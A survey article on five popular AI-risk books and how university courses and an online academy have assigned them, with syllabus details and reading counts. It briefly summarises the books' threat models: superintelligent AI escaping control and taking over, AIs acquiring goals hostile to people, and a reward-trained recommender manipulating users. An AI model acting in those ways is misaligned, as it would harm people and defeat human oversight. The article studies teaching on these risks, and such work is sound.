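# Popular Books on AI Risk as University Course Texts

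## Trade books, textbooks and the five titles

Popular books on AI risk explain to general readers how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could greatly harm humanity and how people might prevent it. Some university instructors assign these books, mainly five that were not originally written as textbooks: *Superintelligence* (2014), *Life 3.0* (2017), *Human Compatible* (2019), *The Alignment Problem* (2020) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

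An instructor may have one term to teach philosophy, politics and history students who have never trained a machine learning model. Research papers are usually free and up to date, but most are written for other researchers. The leading AI textbook is for students who want to build AI systems. A twenty-dollar paperback needs no preparation, and students might finish it, but its author is usually arguing for something, and it doesn't cover developments in AI since it was printed. Since 2024 there has also been a textbook on the risks themselves, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), which anyone can read free online. It assumes no technical knowledge of AI, according to *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Center for AI Safety, 2024), the announcement from the organisation Hendrycks directs.

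### How a trade book differs from a textbook

A trade book is aimed at general readers and sold through ordinary bookshops, without exercises or other teaching apparatus. A textbook is written for teaching, covers its subject in order and usually has exercises. In *What Do Publishers Do?*, a chapter of his 2008 guide for scholarly authors, Germano writes that trade publishers depend on reaching as many people as possible quickly. Textbook publishers work out what teachers need for a particular course, supply it, and then revise it on short cycles. Germano repeats an unkind definition of a textbook as a book that no student would keep and no professor could use two years later.

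The editing differs too. Textbook houses commonly employ developmental editors, who may reorganise a chaotic manuscript or take charge of its illustrations and permissions, and Germano says such editors are rare in other branches of publishing. Trade houses are likelier to pay for a line edit, in which someone combs through the manuscript for sense and rhythm. That probably explains some of the appeal of trade books to a tired undergraduate. They also carry less scholarly apparatus, because their authors want a broad, educated readership and are not addressing other scholars, as the university presses' association notes in AUPresses' *How do university presses market scholarly titles with general-interest appeal?*

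Most academic publishers must put every book, including trade titles, through some kind of peer review, though the form varies more for trade titles than for academic ones, according to University of Wisconsin Press' *Why does my book for general readers need to be peer reviewed?* (2025). Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*, so outside readers probably vetted it. The other four came from commercial publishers, which have no such obligation.

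Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has written both a textbook and a trade book, so the two kinds can be compared directly. His textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first appeared in 1995 and reached its fourth edition in 2020. It has 1,136 pages, and InformIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists a companion website with interactive exercises, video tutorials and sample code. Kirkus Reviews called *Human Compatible* (2019) Russell's "trade debut". That book has no exercises, and its closest equivalent to teaching material is four optional appendices on search, logic, probability and learning.

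Trade books and textbooks are also revised differently. When Penguin reissued *Human Compatible* in 2023, Russell added an afterword of about 25 pages on developments since 2019, but the first chapter still counts self-driving cars and intelligent personal assistants among the advances "already in the pipeline".

The two books also differ in stance, meaning the conclusion a book argues for and how it treats those who disagree. The textbook's final section is titled "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that the section raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion, whereas the trade book was written to reach one.

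Trade books can also be much cheaper than textbooks. Porchlight Books' *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the Russell and Norvig hardcover at $246.65, while paperbacks of *Life 3.0* and *The Alignment Problem* cost $19 and $20 at the MIT Press Bookstore. *NACS Student Watch Report* (Hershman, 2026), a survey of about 11,000 students by the campus stores' trade association, found that college students spent an average of $338 on all their required materials in 2025–26, down from $701 in 2007–08. The Russell and Norvig hardcover would take nearly three quarters of that average, and a paperback about 6 per cent. About one student in four went without at least one of their course materials, so instructors have some reason to consider price. Hendrycks's textbook costs £82.99 in print, but the digital version is free.

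Books can change category. Germano cites Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which began as a trade novel and became a widely adopted text. A course text is any book, or part of a book, that a syllabus requires. A whole-book assignment covers all or nearly all of one book, while an excerpt assignment covers a chapter or some pages of it among other readings.

Length strongly influences which of these books an instructor picks. The five total nearly 2,000 pages, counting paperback editions for all but the newest, which is counted in hardcover. Assigning all of them would mean about 140 pages a week over a fourteen-week semester, and few instructors would attempt that. Assigning one would mean 20 to 35 pages a week, and less in practice, since the page counts include notes and indexes. The ten chapters of *Human Compatible*, for example, end on page 256 of a 384-page paperback.

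### The terms the books use

**Deep learning** is the method behind current AI. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, and deep learning trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A program compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the rules the network ends up following, and its builders usually can't work them out from the numbers. Russell dates the first dramatic results to about 2011, in speech recognition, object recognition and machine translation.

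A **large language model**, such as ChatGPT, is a deep learning system that developers train first to predict text, one word or fragment at a time, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. An **agent**, in the current sense, is a large language model with tools, such as a web browser or command line, and a goal that it pursues over many steps.

**Reinforcement learning** means training a system by rewarding some outcomes of its actions more than others, so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A Go-playing program can be rewarded for winning, and a language model for answers that people rate highly or for code that passes an automatic test of whether it runs. Problems arise when the reward doesn't match what the designers intended. Russell's example is a social media algorithm rewarded for clicks, which, he argues, learns to alter its users' minds to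 get more clicks.

**Alignment** means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. A system could understand what people want and still not pursue it. In an interview with Fitch in *Letter from Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that psychopaths are often good at reading other people but unmoved by their pain. He expected a sufficiently advanced AI to be good at reading people too, but to lack the motive to help them unless somebody managed to design it in.

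A **superintelligence** is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Bostrom, in a definition that Fitch quotes, describes a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess.

An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second category includes a future in which everyone survives but lives under machine rulers that no one could ever remove. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

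### The five books

Bostrom, then a professor at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. The hardcover had 352 pages, and the 2016 paperback has 432, with a new afterword. He argues that a superintelligence would be very hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals, so humanity needs to solve the control problem before anyone builds one. The publisher's page for the paperback (Bostrom, 2016) describes the book as "suitable for the general reader" but also quotes the *Sunday Telegraph* calling it "A damn hard read". Bostrom told Fitch that he had no real target audience and wrote for an earlier version of himself. That earlier self had a background in physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic as well as philosophy, which is relevant when considering the book for first-year students.

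Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has funded AI safety research. Penguin published his book *Life 3.0* on 29 August 2017, and the American paperback has 384 pages. Tegmark's main claim is that AI could transform the human future more than any other technology, for better or worse, and that everyone should have a part in deciding which future to aim for. The book is intended for almost any reader, and according to the publisher, its topics range from career advice for children to the physical limits of life in the cosmos.

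Russell's *Human Compatible* followed on 8 October 2019 and runs to 352 pages in the American hardcover. He argues that the field has gone wrong by building machines to achieve fixed objectives. *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that Russell directs, summarises his alternative as machines that remain uncertain about the human preferences they have to satisfy. He wrote for a general audience and says the opening part on intelligence needs no technical background, but he also hoped to make AI specialists rethink their assumptions.

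Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, is a technology writer and a visiting scholar at Berkeley. The book appeared in October 2020, and the 2021 paperback has 496 pages, the most of the five titles. Christian reports more than he argues, but his broad thesis is that machine learning systems already fail to do what people mean, in areas such as hiring and bail decisions, and that the same failure could become far more dangerous as the systems grow more capable. The publisher's description of *The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2021) leads with biased résumé screening and criminal justice. CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) presents the book as a chronicle of technical AI safety research. Both descriptions are fair, and they suggest why the book could suit general readers who care about either discrimination or extinction.

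*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is the last and shortest of the five titles, at 272 pages. It went on sale on 16 September 2025, at $30 in the United States. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Nate Soares, who previously worked at Microsoft and Google, is its president. The book's title states its thesis, and the publisher's summary adds that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that conflict with ours and that humanity would lose the conflict by a wide margin. The book is for general readers, and its endorsers include Steve Bannon, the musician Grimes and a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

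The authors also recommend one another's books. Russell and Tegmark both praise *Superintelligence*, Bostrom praises *Life 3.0*, Tegmark and Christian praise *Human Compatible*, Russell praises *The Alignment Problem*, and Tegmark calls the Yudkowsky and Soares book the most important of the decade. Christian has also long participated in Russell's research centre. These writers disagree, particularly about what to do next, but assigning two of the five books may not give students two independent opinions on whether the danger is real.

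### What each author could have known

The books came out over eleven years in which AI changed more than it had in the previous several decades, so a reader needs to know which AI systems existed when each one was published.

| Date | AI milestone | Book |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, a deep neural network, wins an image recognition contest by a wide margin | |
| July 2014 | | *Superintelligence* |
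| March 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, a former world champion, at Go | |
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind modern language models | |
| August 2017 | | *Life 3.0* |
| October 2019 | | *Human Compatible* |
| May 2020 | OpenAI announces GPT-3, a language model that can pick up many tasks from a few written examples | |
| October 2020 | | *The Alignment Problem* |
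| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public | |
| September 2025 | | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| 2026 | Language models work as agents on long tasks, alone or in teams | |

Bostrom wrote his book when deep learning was good at labelling photographs but no machine could hold a sensible conversation. The paperback, with its afterword, came out four months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. Russell notes that some experts had not expected a machine to beat the best human players until 2097, if ever.

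Tegmark could draw on AlphaGo, but the transformer paper appeared about eleven weeks before his book, too late to shape it, and few people at the time foresaw its influence. Russell had two more years and could have read about early transformer language models, but the main text of *Human Compatible* predates any chatbot that a student would recognise. He wrote his 2023 afterword after ChatGPT's release, so an instructor who wants it has to order an edition that includes it.

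Christian's book is the borderline case, because OpenAI announced GPT-3 less than five months before it was published. By then, a book of nearly 500 pages was probably almost finished. Yudkowsky and Soares are the only two of the six authors who wrote their main text after the release of ChatGPT, and even their book went to press before the agents of 2026.

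## Which university courses assign the books

Universities keep no shared list of the books their courses use. The nearest substitute is a collection of syllabi kept by the nonprofit Open Syllabus. According to its *Dataset Documentation*, version 2.14 of the collection contains 32,941,092 syllabi from about 11,000 colleges and universities. About three quarters come from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Most date from the past ten years, when all five books except *Superintelligence* came out.

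### What a count from Open Syllabus would mean

Open Syllabus collects most of its syllabi by automatically crawling public university websites, and some instructors send in their own. One language-processing model divides each document into sections, and a second splits each citation into fields such as title, author and publisher. The system then searches about 100 million bibliographic records for a match. This has produced 147 million citations to 4.4 million different works.

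Open Syllabus counts a book once for each syllabus that names it, so the count for *Superintelligence* would include syllabi that mention the book without requiring it. The documentation gives totals for the whole collection but not for individual trade books, so it doesn't show how the five rank. Open Syllabus publishes counts by title in a separate search tool, Analytics, but those counts are likely to be distorted in several ways.

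Coverage is probably the largest problem. In an overview written when its collection held 21 million syllabi, Open Syllabus estimated that it had about 6 per cent of US courses from the previous several years, and said it didn't know how representative they were. Only about half of the syllabi contained assigned readings. Many instructors post their reading lists only in password-protected course software such as Blackboard or Canvas, which the crawler can't access. Large introductory courses probably rely on such software more than small seminars do, though this is only a guess. If so, seminars will look more common than they are.

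The collection also lags behind the current year. *Superintelligence* has been out for twelve years and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for less than fifteen months, so a low number of mentions for the newer book would be very weak evidence of how instructors have received it.

Open Syllabus records whether a reading is required or recommended when the syllabus makes this clear, but Analytics counts a title under "suggested reading" the same as one that every student must buy. It also doesn't adjust for class size, so a seminar of fifteen and an online course with thousands of students each add one to the count.

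Finally, the matching isn't perfect. The software looks for a title together with an author's surname, and it agrees with human labelling a little over 90 per cent of the time. Instructors sometimes abbreviate titles, as in a schedule from George Mason University in Virginia that lists one week's reading as "Bostrom SI ch 1-2" and gives the full title on a separate page. If the crawler saved only the schedule, the software would probably miss the book.

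### Dean Taciuch's course at George Mason

Individual syllabi are more informative than a count because they show how much of a book the instructor assigned and what came before and after it. The longest public series of syllabi is from Dean Taciuch, who teaches honours seminars at George Mason and keeps his old schedules online. Over eight years he assigned two of the five books in full, first one and then the other, before dropping both.

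Taciuch (2017) was already teaching all of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in spring 2017, in the course *Technology in Contemporary Society*. The class spent its first four weeks on *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener explained cybernetics, the science of control and communication in machines and living things, to non-experts. It then spent a week on the technological singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will transform the world faster than people can follow, and five teaching weeks on the fifteen chapters and afterword of *Superintelligence*. A later week, headed "On the Other Hand", paired the inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for his optimism about AI, with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in which the computer scientist Bill Joy argued for giving up some dangerous technologies altogether.

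By fall 2022 the course had become Honors 360. Taciuch's *Honors 360* (2022) cuts the Wiener reading to five chapters, again gives Bostrom five weeks, and then spends three weeks on consciousness and the self, with *Artificial You* by the philosopher Susan Schneider as the main text. The class was scheduled to finish *Superintelligence* on 23 October, about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

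The next class, in spring 2023, had ChatGPT on its list of topics for the first week. Taciuch dropped Wiener, added a set of short pieces by philosophers on GPT-3, and spread *Superintelligence* over seven teaching weeks, more than he gave any of the five books in any other term (Taciuch, *Honors 360*, 2023). The only printed books were Bostrom's and Schneider's. A chapter summary and class discussion counted for 15 per cent of the grade and weekly discussion for another 15 per cent, so nearly a third of the grade depended on keeping up with the reading (Taciuch, *Honors 360*, 2023). In the autumn, Taciuch put Wiener back at the start and cut *Superintelligence* back to five weeks (Taciuch, *Honors 360*, 2023). That is the last term with *Superintelligence* on the schedule.

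Russell replaced Bostrom in spring 2024. The book list in Taciuch's *Honors 360* (2024) has Wiener, *Human Compatible* and Schneider, and the course description opens with cybernetics. Students spent three weeks on Wiener and one on the singularity, and then read Russell's ten chapters between 19 February and 31 March, as George Mason University's *Course Schedule* sets out. The order suits the book, since Russell quotes Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The schedule leaves out Russell's 2023 afterword, though, and with it his account of what had happened in AI since 2019. (In 2017 Taciuch had assigned Bostrom's afterword.)

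*Human Compatible* was the only book assigned in fall 2024, when the course was titled "AI and Human Values". Taciuch (2024) also assigned the Wiener paper that Russell quotes, as background reading. The class was scheduled to finish Russell's book by 6 October and then spend a week on AI and protein folding.

The class then had a week headed "AI Risks", for which Taciuch's *Honors 360* (2024) lists three readings. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue in *Scientific American* that people should attend to the harm AI already causes, and call talk of human extinction hype. Josh Dzieza writes in *The Verge* about the people who label data for AI companies. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Bender and colleagues, covers the costs and biases of large language models. None of the three is a review of *Human Compatible*. They dispute the importance of the danger Russell writes about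 or discuss other dangers, so a student would have had to work out what they imply for his argument.

The spring 2025 schedule for *Honors 360* (Taciuch, 2025) included none of the five books. Taciuch assigned a book by Kurzweil for most of the term, with two weeks of Schneider in the middle and "Stochastic Parrots" in week 5. The Kurzweil book's title isn't on the schedule, but the chapters match *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), his forecast of how AI will merge with human life. The final week covered AI safety.

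Public sources give no further detail. George Mason University's catalogue page for a fall 2026 section of Honors 360, *AI and Human Values* (2026), has the same course title as the fall 2024 class but lists no instructor or books.

Taciuch doesn't explain any of these changes on his course pages, so every reason for them is an inference. He kept *Superintelligence* for two terms after ChatGPT's release, which weakens the obvious explanation that ChatGPT prompted the switch. He may have chosen the spring 2023 books before the release, but that is unlikely for the fall books. Length doesn't explain much either, because he gave the shorter *Human Compatible* five teaching weeks both times, the same as he had given *Superintelligence* in three terms out of four.

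Fall 2024 probably had one book instead of three because the university's requirements had changed. Honors 360 had become an "Apex" course, which must involve an integrative or applied project, and student groups took over the classes from week 10. That would explain the number of books but not the choice of Russell. The course may simply never have been mainly about AI risk. Schneider's book on minds and selves appears in five of the six terms from fall 2022, while the author assigned alongside her changed from Bostrom to Russell to Kurzweil, who is by far the most hopeful of them.

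### Washington and Virginia

An honours section at the University of Washington began reading *Life 3.0* in autumn 2017, six weeks after the book came out. The schedule on University of Washington's *Honors Section*, a page on the computer science department's site, covers the whole book. It lists the prelude and first chapter for 11 October, roughly a chapter a week after that, and the last chapter and epilogue for 6 December. Students had to attend only seven of the nine meetings to get credit.

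The University of Washington's *Honors Section* seems to have been a reading group for new and much-discussed nonfiction, which would explain why it adopted Tegmark's book so quickly in 2017. The following quarter, the section read *Homo Deus*, Yuval Noah Harari's book on the human future. In autumn 2018 it read *The Coddling of the American Mind*, by Greg Lukianoff and Jonathan Haidt, which was only weeks old and is about American campuses, with little about computers. The quick adoption of Tegmark's book could also suggest that the instructor thought the subject urgent, but an interest in new books is a simpler explanation and fits the later choices.

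David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, has taught two courses on AI and humanity, eight years apart. The first was a seminar for up to fifteen third- and fourth-year students, open to any major and requiring no computing background. In *How will Artificial Intelligence change Humanity?*, Evans (2018) named *Superintelligence* and Harari's *Sapiens* as the main books for the first part of term. He left the second half open to follow the students' interests and listed six likely books for it, including *Life 3.0*.

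The term went differently, according to the course's *Schedule*. Students spent four weeks on *Sapiens* and read all of it, along with a review by the anthropologist C. R. Hallpike, who is very critical of Harari. *Superintelligence* had one class, on 15 October, for chapters 1 to 4. Before that, students had read "The AI Revolution", a two-part essay from Tim Urban's blog *Wait But Why* that retells much of Bostrom's argument with cartoons. The next classes covered the television series *Black Mirror* and AI control, followed later by malicious use and fairness. The schedule doesn't include *Life 3.0*.

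A count of courses doesn't show how much each course used a book. If Open Syllabus had collected the syllabus page, it would have credited *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* with one course each. The schedule included four of the fifteen chapters of *Superintelligence*, while *Life 3.0* was one of six books that the class might have read.

Evans's second course, *AI and Humanity* (Evans, 2026), ran in spring 2026 as CS 4501 and required a course in data structures and algorithms, with exceptions for interested students who had enough computing background. From week 8 on, none of the five books is among the readings. The posts collected under *Schedule for Final Presentations* assign or recommend shorter material: a 1955 *Fortune* essay by John von Neumann on surviving technological change, a *New Yorker* article in which the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that AI won't make art,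 a radio segment on computer-composed music, and a detector of AI-written text that students had to try to fool. The course also covered large-scale danger, in an earlier class on "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the risks of powerful AI by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

In *Syllabus*, Evans notes that the 2018 seminar was for students without a computer science background and that "much has changed in AI since 2018, although not so much about humans". He doesn't connect the latter remark to his choice of readings, so it may not explain that choice. Unlike the 2018 students, the 2026 students were expected to manage research papers. Evans also planned to assign fairly little reading so that students could read closely, and a 400-page book of any age would fit badly with that plan.

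### Courses and campus readings since 2025

Within about seven months of publication, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was on the reading schedule of a sociology course at Bucknell University in Pennsylvania, SOCI 355, *Technology, Power and Politics* (Bucknell, 2026). Early in the term, the instructor, Alexander Riley, posted older works on technology, including a few pages of Lewis Mumford's *Technics and Civilization* and an essay by the German social theorist Arnold Gehlen (the class date is given in *Gehlen, "Man and Technique"*, Riley, 2026). In March and April the class read *Superbloom*, Nicholas Carr's 2025 book on how communication technology divides people, and it finished with Yudkowsky and Soares. Read alongside these works, their book is part of a long argument about whether people control their machines, which students can join without knowing anything about neural networks.

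Riley had each student introduce two readings with a ten-to-fifteen-minute talk and discussion questions. Students also posted summaries and wrote a final essay of around 4,000 words, which had to draw on the course readings and films. On 22 April, one student covered chapters 3 and 4 and another covered chapters 5 and 6 (Bucknell, 2026). Those chapters contain much of the core argument about how an AI could come to behave as if it wanted things and why a mind with alien wants would be bad for people. In Bucknell's *student writing* (2026), the first student calls the prospect of extinction "an incredibly hard pill to swallow". How much of the book Riley assigned beyond those four chapters isn't public.

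At least one college has used *The Alignment Problem* as a community read rather than a course text. Many American colleges run common reading programmes, in which they pick one book for new students, or for everybody, and often invite the author to speak. At Bowdoin College in Maine, the Hastings Initiative for AI and Humanity chose Christian's book for a community read in autumn 2025, five years after it was published. Bowdoin's *The Alignment Problem with Brian Christian* (2025) announces an evening event on 6 October and a 75-minute workshop for faculty earlier the same day, aimed at interested non-specialists. Nobody had to read the book for a grade, but the choice shows that a college with its own AI programme thought it would suit both professors and first-year students. Other colleges may have chosen it too, or another of the five books.

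Many instructors assign none of these books. Harvard's graduate course is an unlikely place for a trade book anyway, since it requires proficiency with proofs and probability (Barak, 2025, *AI Safety*). Jack Reilly's spring 2026 seminar on AI politics and policy at Syracuse University is more telling, because its students are the kind of readers these books were written for. The seminar assumes no knowledge of AI or computer science and involves no programming, yet it requires no books (Reilly, *Overview*). The required material is all online, and the one recommended title is *Mind Design III*, an anthology on philosophy and AI. Reilly warns that the reading level is high and may not suit first-year students.

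### The courses compared

| Course | Department or programme | Students | Term | Book | Share assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Mason, Honors 353 | Honors College | Honours undergraduates | Spring 2017 | *Superintelligence* | All 15 chapters and the afterword |
| George Mason, Honors 360 | Honors College | Honours undergraduates | Fall 2022, spring 2023, fall 2023 | *Superintelligence* | All 15 chapters |
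| George Mason, Honors 360 | Honors College | Honours undergraduates | Spring 2024, fall 2024 | *Human Compatible* | All 10 chapters, no afterword |
| George Mason, Honors 360 | Honors College | Honours undergraduates | Spring 2025 | None of the five | |
| Washington, honours section | Computer science | Honours students | Autumn 2017 | *Life 3.0* | The whole book |
| Virginia, PAVS 4500 | Pavilion Seminars | Third- and fourth-years, any major | Fall 2018 | *Superintelligence* | Chapters 1–4 on the schedule |
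| Virginia, CS 4501 | Computer science | Undergraduates with some computing | Spring 2026 | None of the five from week 8 on | |
| Bucknell, SOCI 355 | Sociology | Undergraduates | Spring 2026 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | At least chapters 3–6 |
| Syracuse, AI policy seminar | Politics and policy | Upper-level undergraduates and graduates | Spring 2026 | None required | |

Instructors assigned a whole book in seven of the nine terms in the table in which one of the five books was used, but Taciuch taught six of those seven. Of the four instructors, two assigned whole books, Evans scheduled only four chapters, and Riley assigned at least four chapters and possibly more. All seven whole-book terms were honours classes, whose students are selected by the university and may be readier than most to finish a long book, so anyone planning a required course for 200 first-years can't learn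 much from them.

The table also has no course that assigned *The Alignment Problem*, but this is weak evidence that instructors avoid it. Assigned excerpts, such as a chapter on bias in an ethics course, are generally harder to find than a book that fills half a term. The table's nine rows are also not the full list, since instructors at the University of Florida, Columbia and King's have assigned books from the group as well.

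The rows are also not a random sample, because they come from instructors who put their syllabi on the open web and left them there, sometimes for nine years. These instructors may assign different books from their colleagues, perhaps because they are more at ease with technology or more inclined to design their own courses than to teach from a department's standard list. The rows can show that a practice exists, such as a sociologist teaching Yudkowsky and Soares, but not how common it is or whether it is growing.

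A syllabus shows only what the instructor planned. Taciuch warns at the top of every schedule that the readings "will almost certainly change" and that the class may not discuss all of them. Some students never get the book, and others buy it and stop at chapter 2. Bucknell's students left better evidence than most because they had to present particular chapters to the class, but each summary shows only that one person read two chapters. There is no public evidence of how far students in the other courses got.

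## The case for building a course on one book

The argument that advanced AI is dangerous depends on a series of claims about what machines might become able to do, how quickly, what they would try to achieve, and why people couldn't just switch them off. A book's author has to make these claims fit together, whereas a dozen articles by different authors will cover them in different vocabularies, and nobody has to connect them. If the step from "very capable" to "dangerous" fails in a book, students know who made it and can turn back to check what the author promised to prove.

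That is probably the best reason to spend several weeks on one book, but there are practical ones too. Readers can skip any mathematics in the five books, so a history student can start in week 1. Everyone has the same text, so a student can answer a classmate's objection by pointing to a paragraph. An instructor from outside computer science has to master one text before term instead of thirty.

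The 394 students in *Encouraging Students to Read* (Starcher and Proffitt, 2011) thought a good textbook should cost $50 or less. *Life 3.0*, *The Alignment Problem* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cost well under that, while Russell and Norvig's textbook costs far more. But free papers and Hendrycks's free digital textbook also meet the limit, so price only favours a trade book over commercial textbooks or over several trade books. The students also wanted short chapters and prose that was easy to understand, which *Superintelligence*, described as a "damn hard read", may not offer.

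### Chris Dorst's course at Florida

Chris Dorst nevertheless chose *Superintelligence* for a philosophy course at the University of Florida in spring 2021. His syllabus, *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (Dorst, 2021), lists it as the only required text, with all other readings posted on the course website. The class didn't start reading Bostrom's book until week 7.

Students spent the first three weeks on intelligence. They read a history of intelligence testing and a paper by the philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin, who doubt that IQ tests measure intelligence. The next three weeks were about whether a machine could think. Alan Turing proposed replacing that question with a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and Daniel Dennett defended the test. John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by matching symbols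 according to a rulebook, well enough to fool the Chinese speakers outside. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In a second paper, Dennett argued that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as having them.

Over the following eight weeks the class read 14 of Bostrom's 15 chapters, one or two a week. Dorst's stated aim was for the class to "critically evaluate" the book "on the basis of our earlier topics". He doesn't explain why he required only one book or why he left out chapter 11, on a world with several competing superintelligent powers.

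The syllabus doesn't explain how those topics bear on Bostrom, but some connections are clear. Chapter 4 is about how fast a machine's intelligence might grow, which requires some quantity that can grow. Students who had just spent three weeks on whether IQ tests measure anything objective could ask what that quantity is, and whether "twice as intelligent" means anything. Bostrom's defenders can reasonably answer that he only needs machines to get better at particular skills such as strategy, persuasion and hacking. He discusses such skills in chapter 6, which the class read a week later.

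Searle's Chinese room suggests a different, weak objection, that a machine which understands nothing can't be much of a threat. A machine that outmanoeuvres people by shuffling symbols has still outmanoeuvred them. Working out why the objection fails teaches students that Bostrom's argument depends on what a machine does and hardly at all on whether it has an inner life.

Dennett is more useful for chapter 7, on the goals a superintelligence would have. He sees nothing mystical about a program with a goal, so students can't dismiss the chapter as science fiction. But they can ask whether real AI systems behave consistently enough for anyone to predict them by assuming a single goal. If they don't, Bostrom needs to explain why a more capable system would. All of these objections depend on the order of the course, because a class that started with Bostrom would have learned his way of talking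 about intelligence and goals before any other.

Dorst's assessment encouraged this kind of reading. He told students to outline each author's main claim, the reasons for it, the alternatives the author considers and why the author rejects them. Two papers of four to five pages and two take-home exams each counted for 20 per cent of the grade, and short quizzes and other small tasks made up the remaining 20 per cent. The first paper was due before the class had read any Bostrom, so at most one paper was about him. The final exam covered the whole semester.

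*Superintelligence* took up only about half of the course, even though it was the only book students had to buy. From week 8 to week 14, however, students read only Bostrom, so any criticism of him had to come from Dorst, the earlier readings or the students themselves. People outside the class can't know how much criticism there was.

### Lens Academy's six weeks on one book

Lens Academy has explained its reasons for using one book more fully than Dorst has, but it is a small nonprofit, not a university. It offers free online teaching about the danger of a superintelligence that doesn't share human goals, and accepts anyone who signs up. Its course *Superintelligence 101* takes about five hours a week for six weeks, and the people taking it have included software engineers, policy professionals and students, according to Lens Academy's invitation to a cohort that started on 22 June 2026.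 Participants read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, work through its claims with an AI tutor and meet weekly in small groups with a facilitator.

Lens Academy built its course on a book because good alternatives were scarce. In *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies*, the post that launched the course, the staff recall that while building an earlier course they struggled to find good, accessible material for most of what they wanted to teach. Often the best introduction they could find was a chapter of this book. The founder later explained, in a comment on a learner's review, that the other Lens courses consist of dozens of disconnected resources and that the team wanted to try something different. He is "pretty happy" with the result but concedes that the book "isn't perfect" and expects to add other material, mainly on the AI safety field and what people can do next.

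The launch post also tries to explain why newcomers seem to like the book more than AI safety specialists do. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for the general public. They present the whole case as a series of claims and use parables and analogies to make each one intuitive, which helps readers who are new to it. Specialists have already heard the case, many of them know it as a minority view in their field, and they would want better evidence. Lens Academy itself says the book "doesn't (deeply) explain the arguments and evidence behind the claims".

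This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the pattern is thin. It consists of one trial book club, which the staff judged a remarkable success, and several people who mentioned the book when they applied for advice calls with another group, AI Safety Quest. One reader replied that he was an insider and liked the book. Someone then suggested it would be more accurate to say that the book does little to change the minds of insiders who think catastrophe is unlikely.

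If the explanation is right, it is awkward for a university instructor. A book that gives newcomers the claims without much of the evidence is a good introduction, but it is not enough on its own. Lens Academy can accept that because its aim is political. It hopes the book will persuade enough readers to bring about a global pause in the development of superintelligence. An instructor who has to grade essays on whether the claims are true will need to give students more evidence.

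Lens Academy says it tries to measure whether people can explain a concept rather than whether they opened the reading. That is the right thing to measure, but its posts about the course include no scores, only a few favourable comments such as "Interactive and thought-provoking".

*Reflections on Lens Academy*, a review by a participant, is the most detailed report. The writer had worried that a single book would be restrictive, but came to think it an excellent choice because each week's discussion built on earlier chapters and everyone had a shared reference point. However, the writer already believed that AI safety was important before joining, and was used to reading papers and research reports. Most of the praise in the review is for the teaching. Participants wrote down everything they could remember of a chapter before looking back at it, then noted what had confused them and what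 they doubted, and only then answered questions. Each had a partner who checked that they had done the reading. Another participant, commenting on the launch post, called the book "table stakes" and said the real value was in the structure around it. Both participants enjoyed the course, but they might also have enjoyed it with twelve articles in place of the book.

### Other instructors' reasons

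Vincent Rollins set out his reasons at length in his undergraduate honours thesis at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, which he defended in April 2018. In it he designed a general education course on AI that he planned to teach with a professor that autumn. The university's library published the thesis the next year as *Designing a General Education Course on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Rollins, 2019).

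He chose none of the five books, although *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* were both available. His four required texts are *Humans Need Not Apply*, a book on automation and jobs by the computer scientist and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan; *In Our Own Image*, George Zarkadakis's history of how people have imagined minds and machines; Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*; and Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. Students spend by far the most time on Kaplan's book. They read nearly all of it between weeks 2 and 6, so the first half of the course is close to a one-book course.

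Rollins explains that most textbooks and introductions to AI are too long for a first reading and may require some knowledge of computer science. He wanted something casual but informative that already had a wide audience, and began with Tim Urban's "The AI Revolution", the blog essay that Evans also assigned at Virginia. He chose Kaplan to get students talking about automation before it affected their careers. He also had reason to avoid textbooks because the honours college told applicants on its proposal form to emphasise primary sources, "not textbook learning". These are good reasons to assign beginners popular writing, but Rollins didn't think they required him to limit himself to one book.

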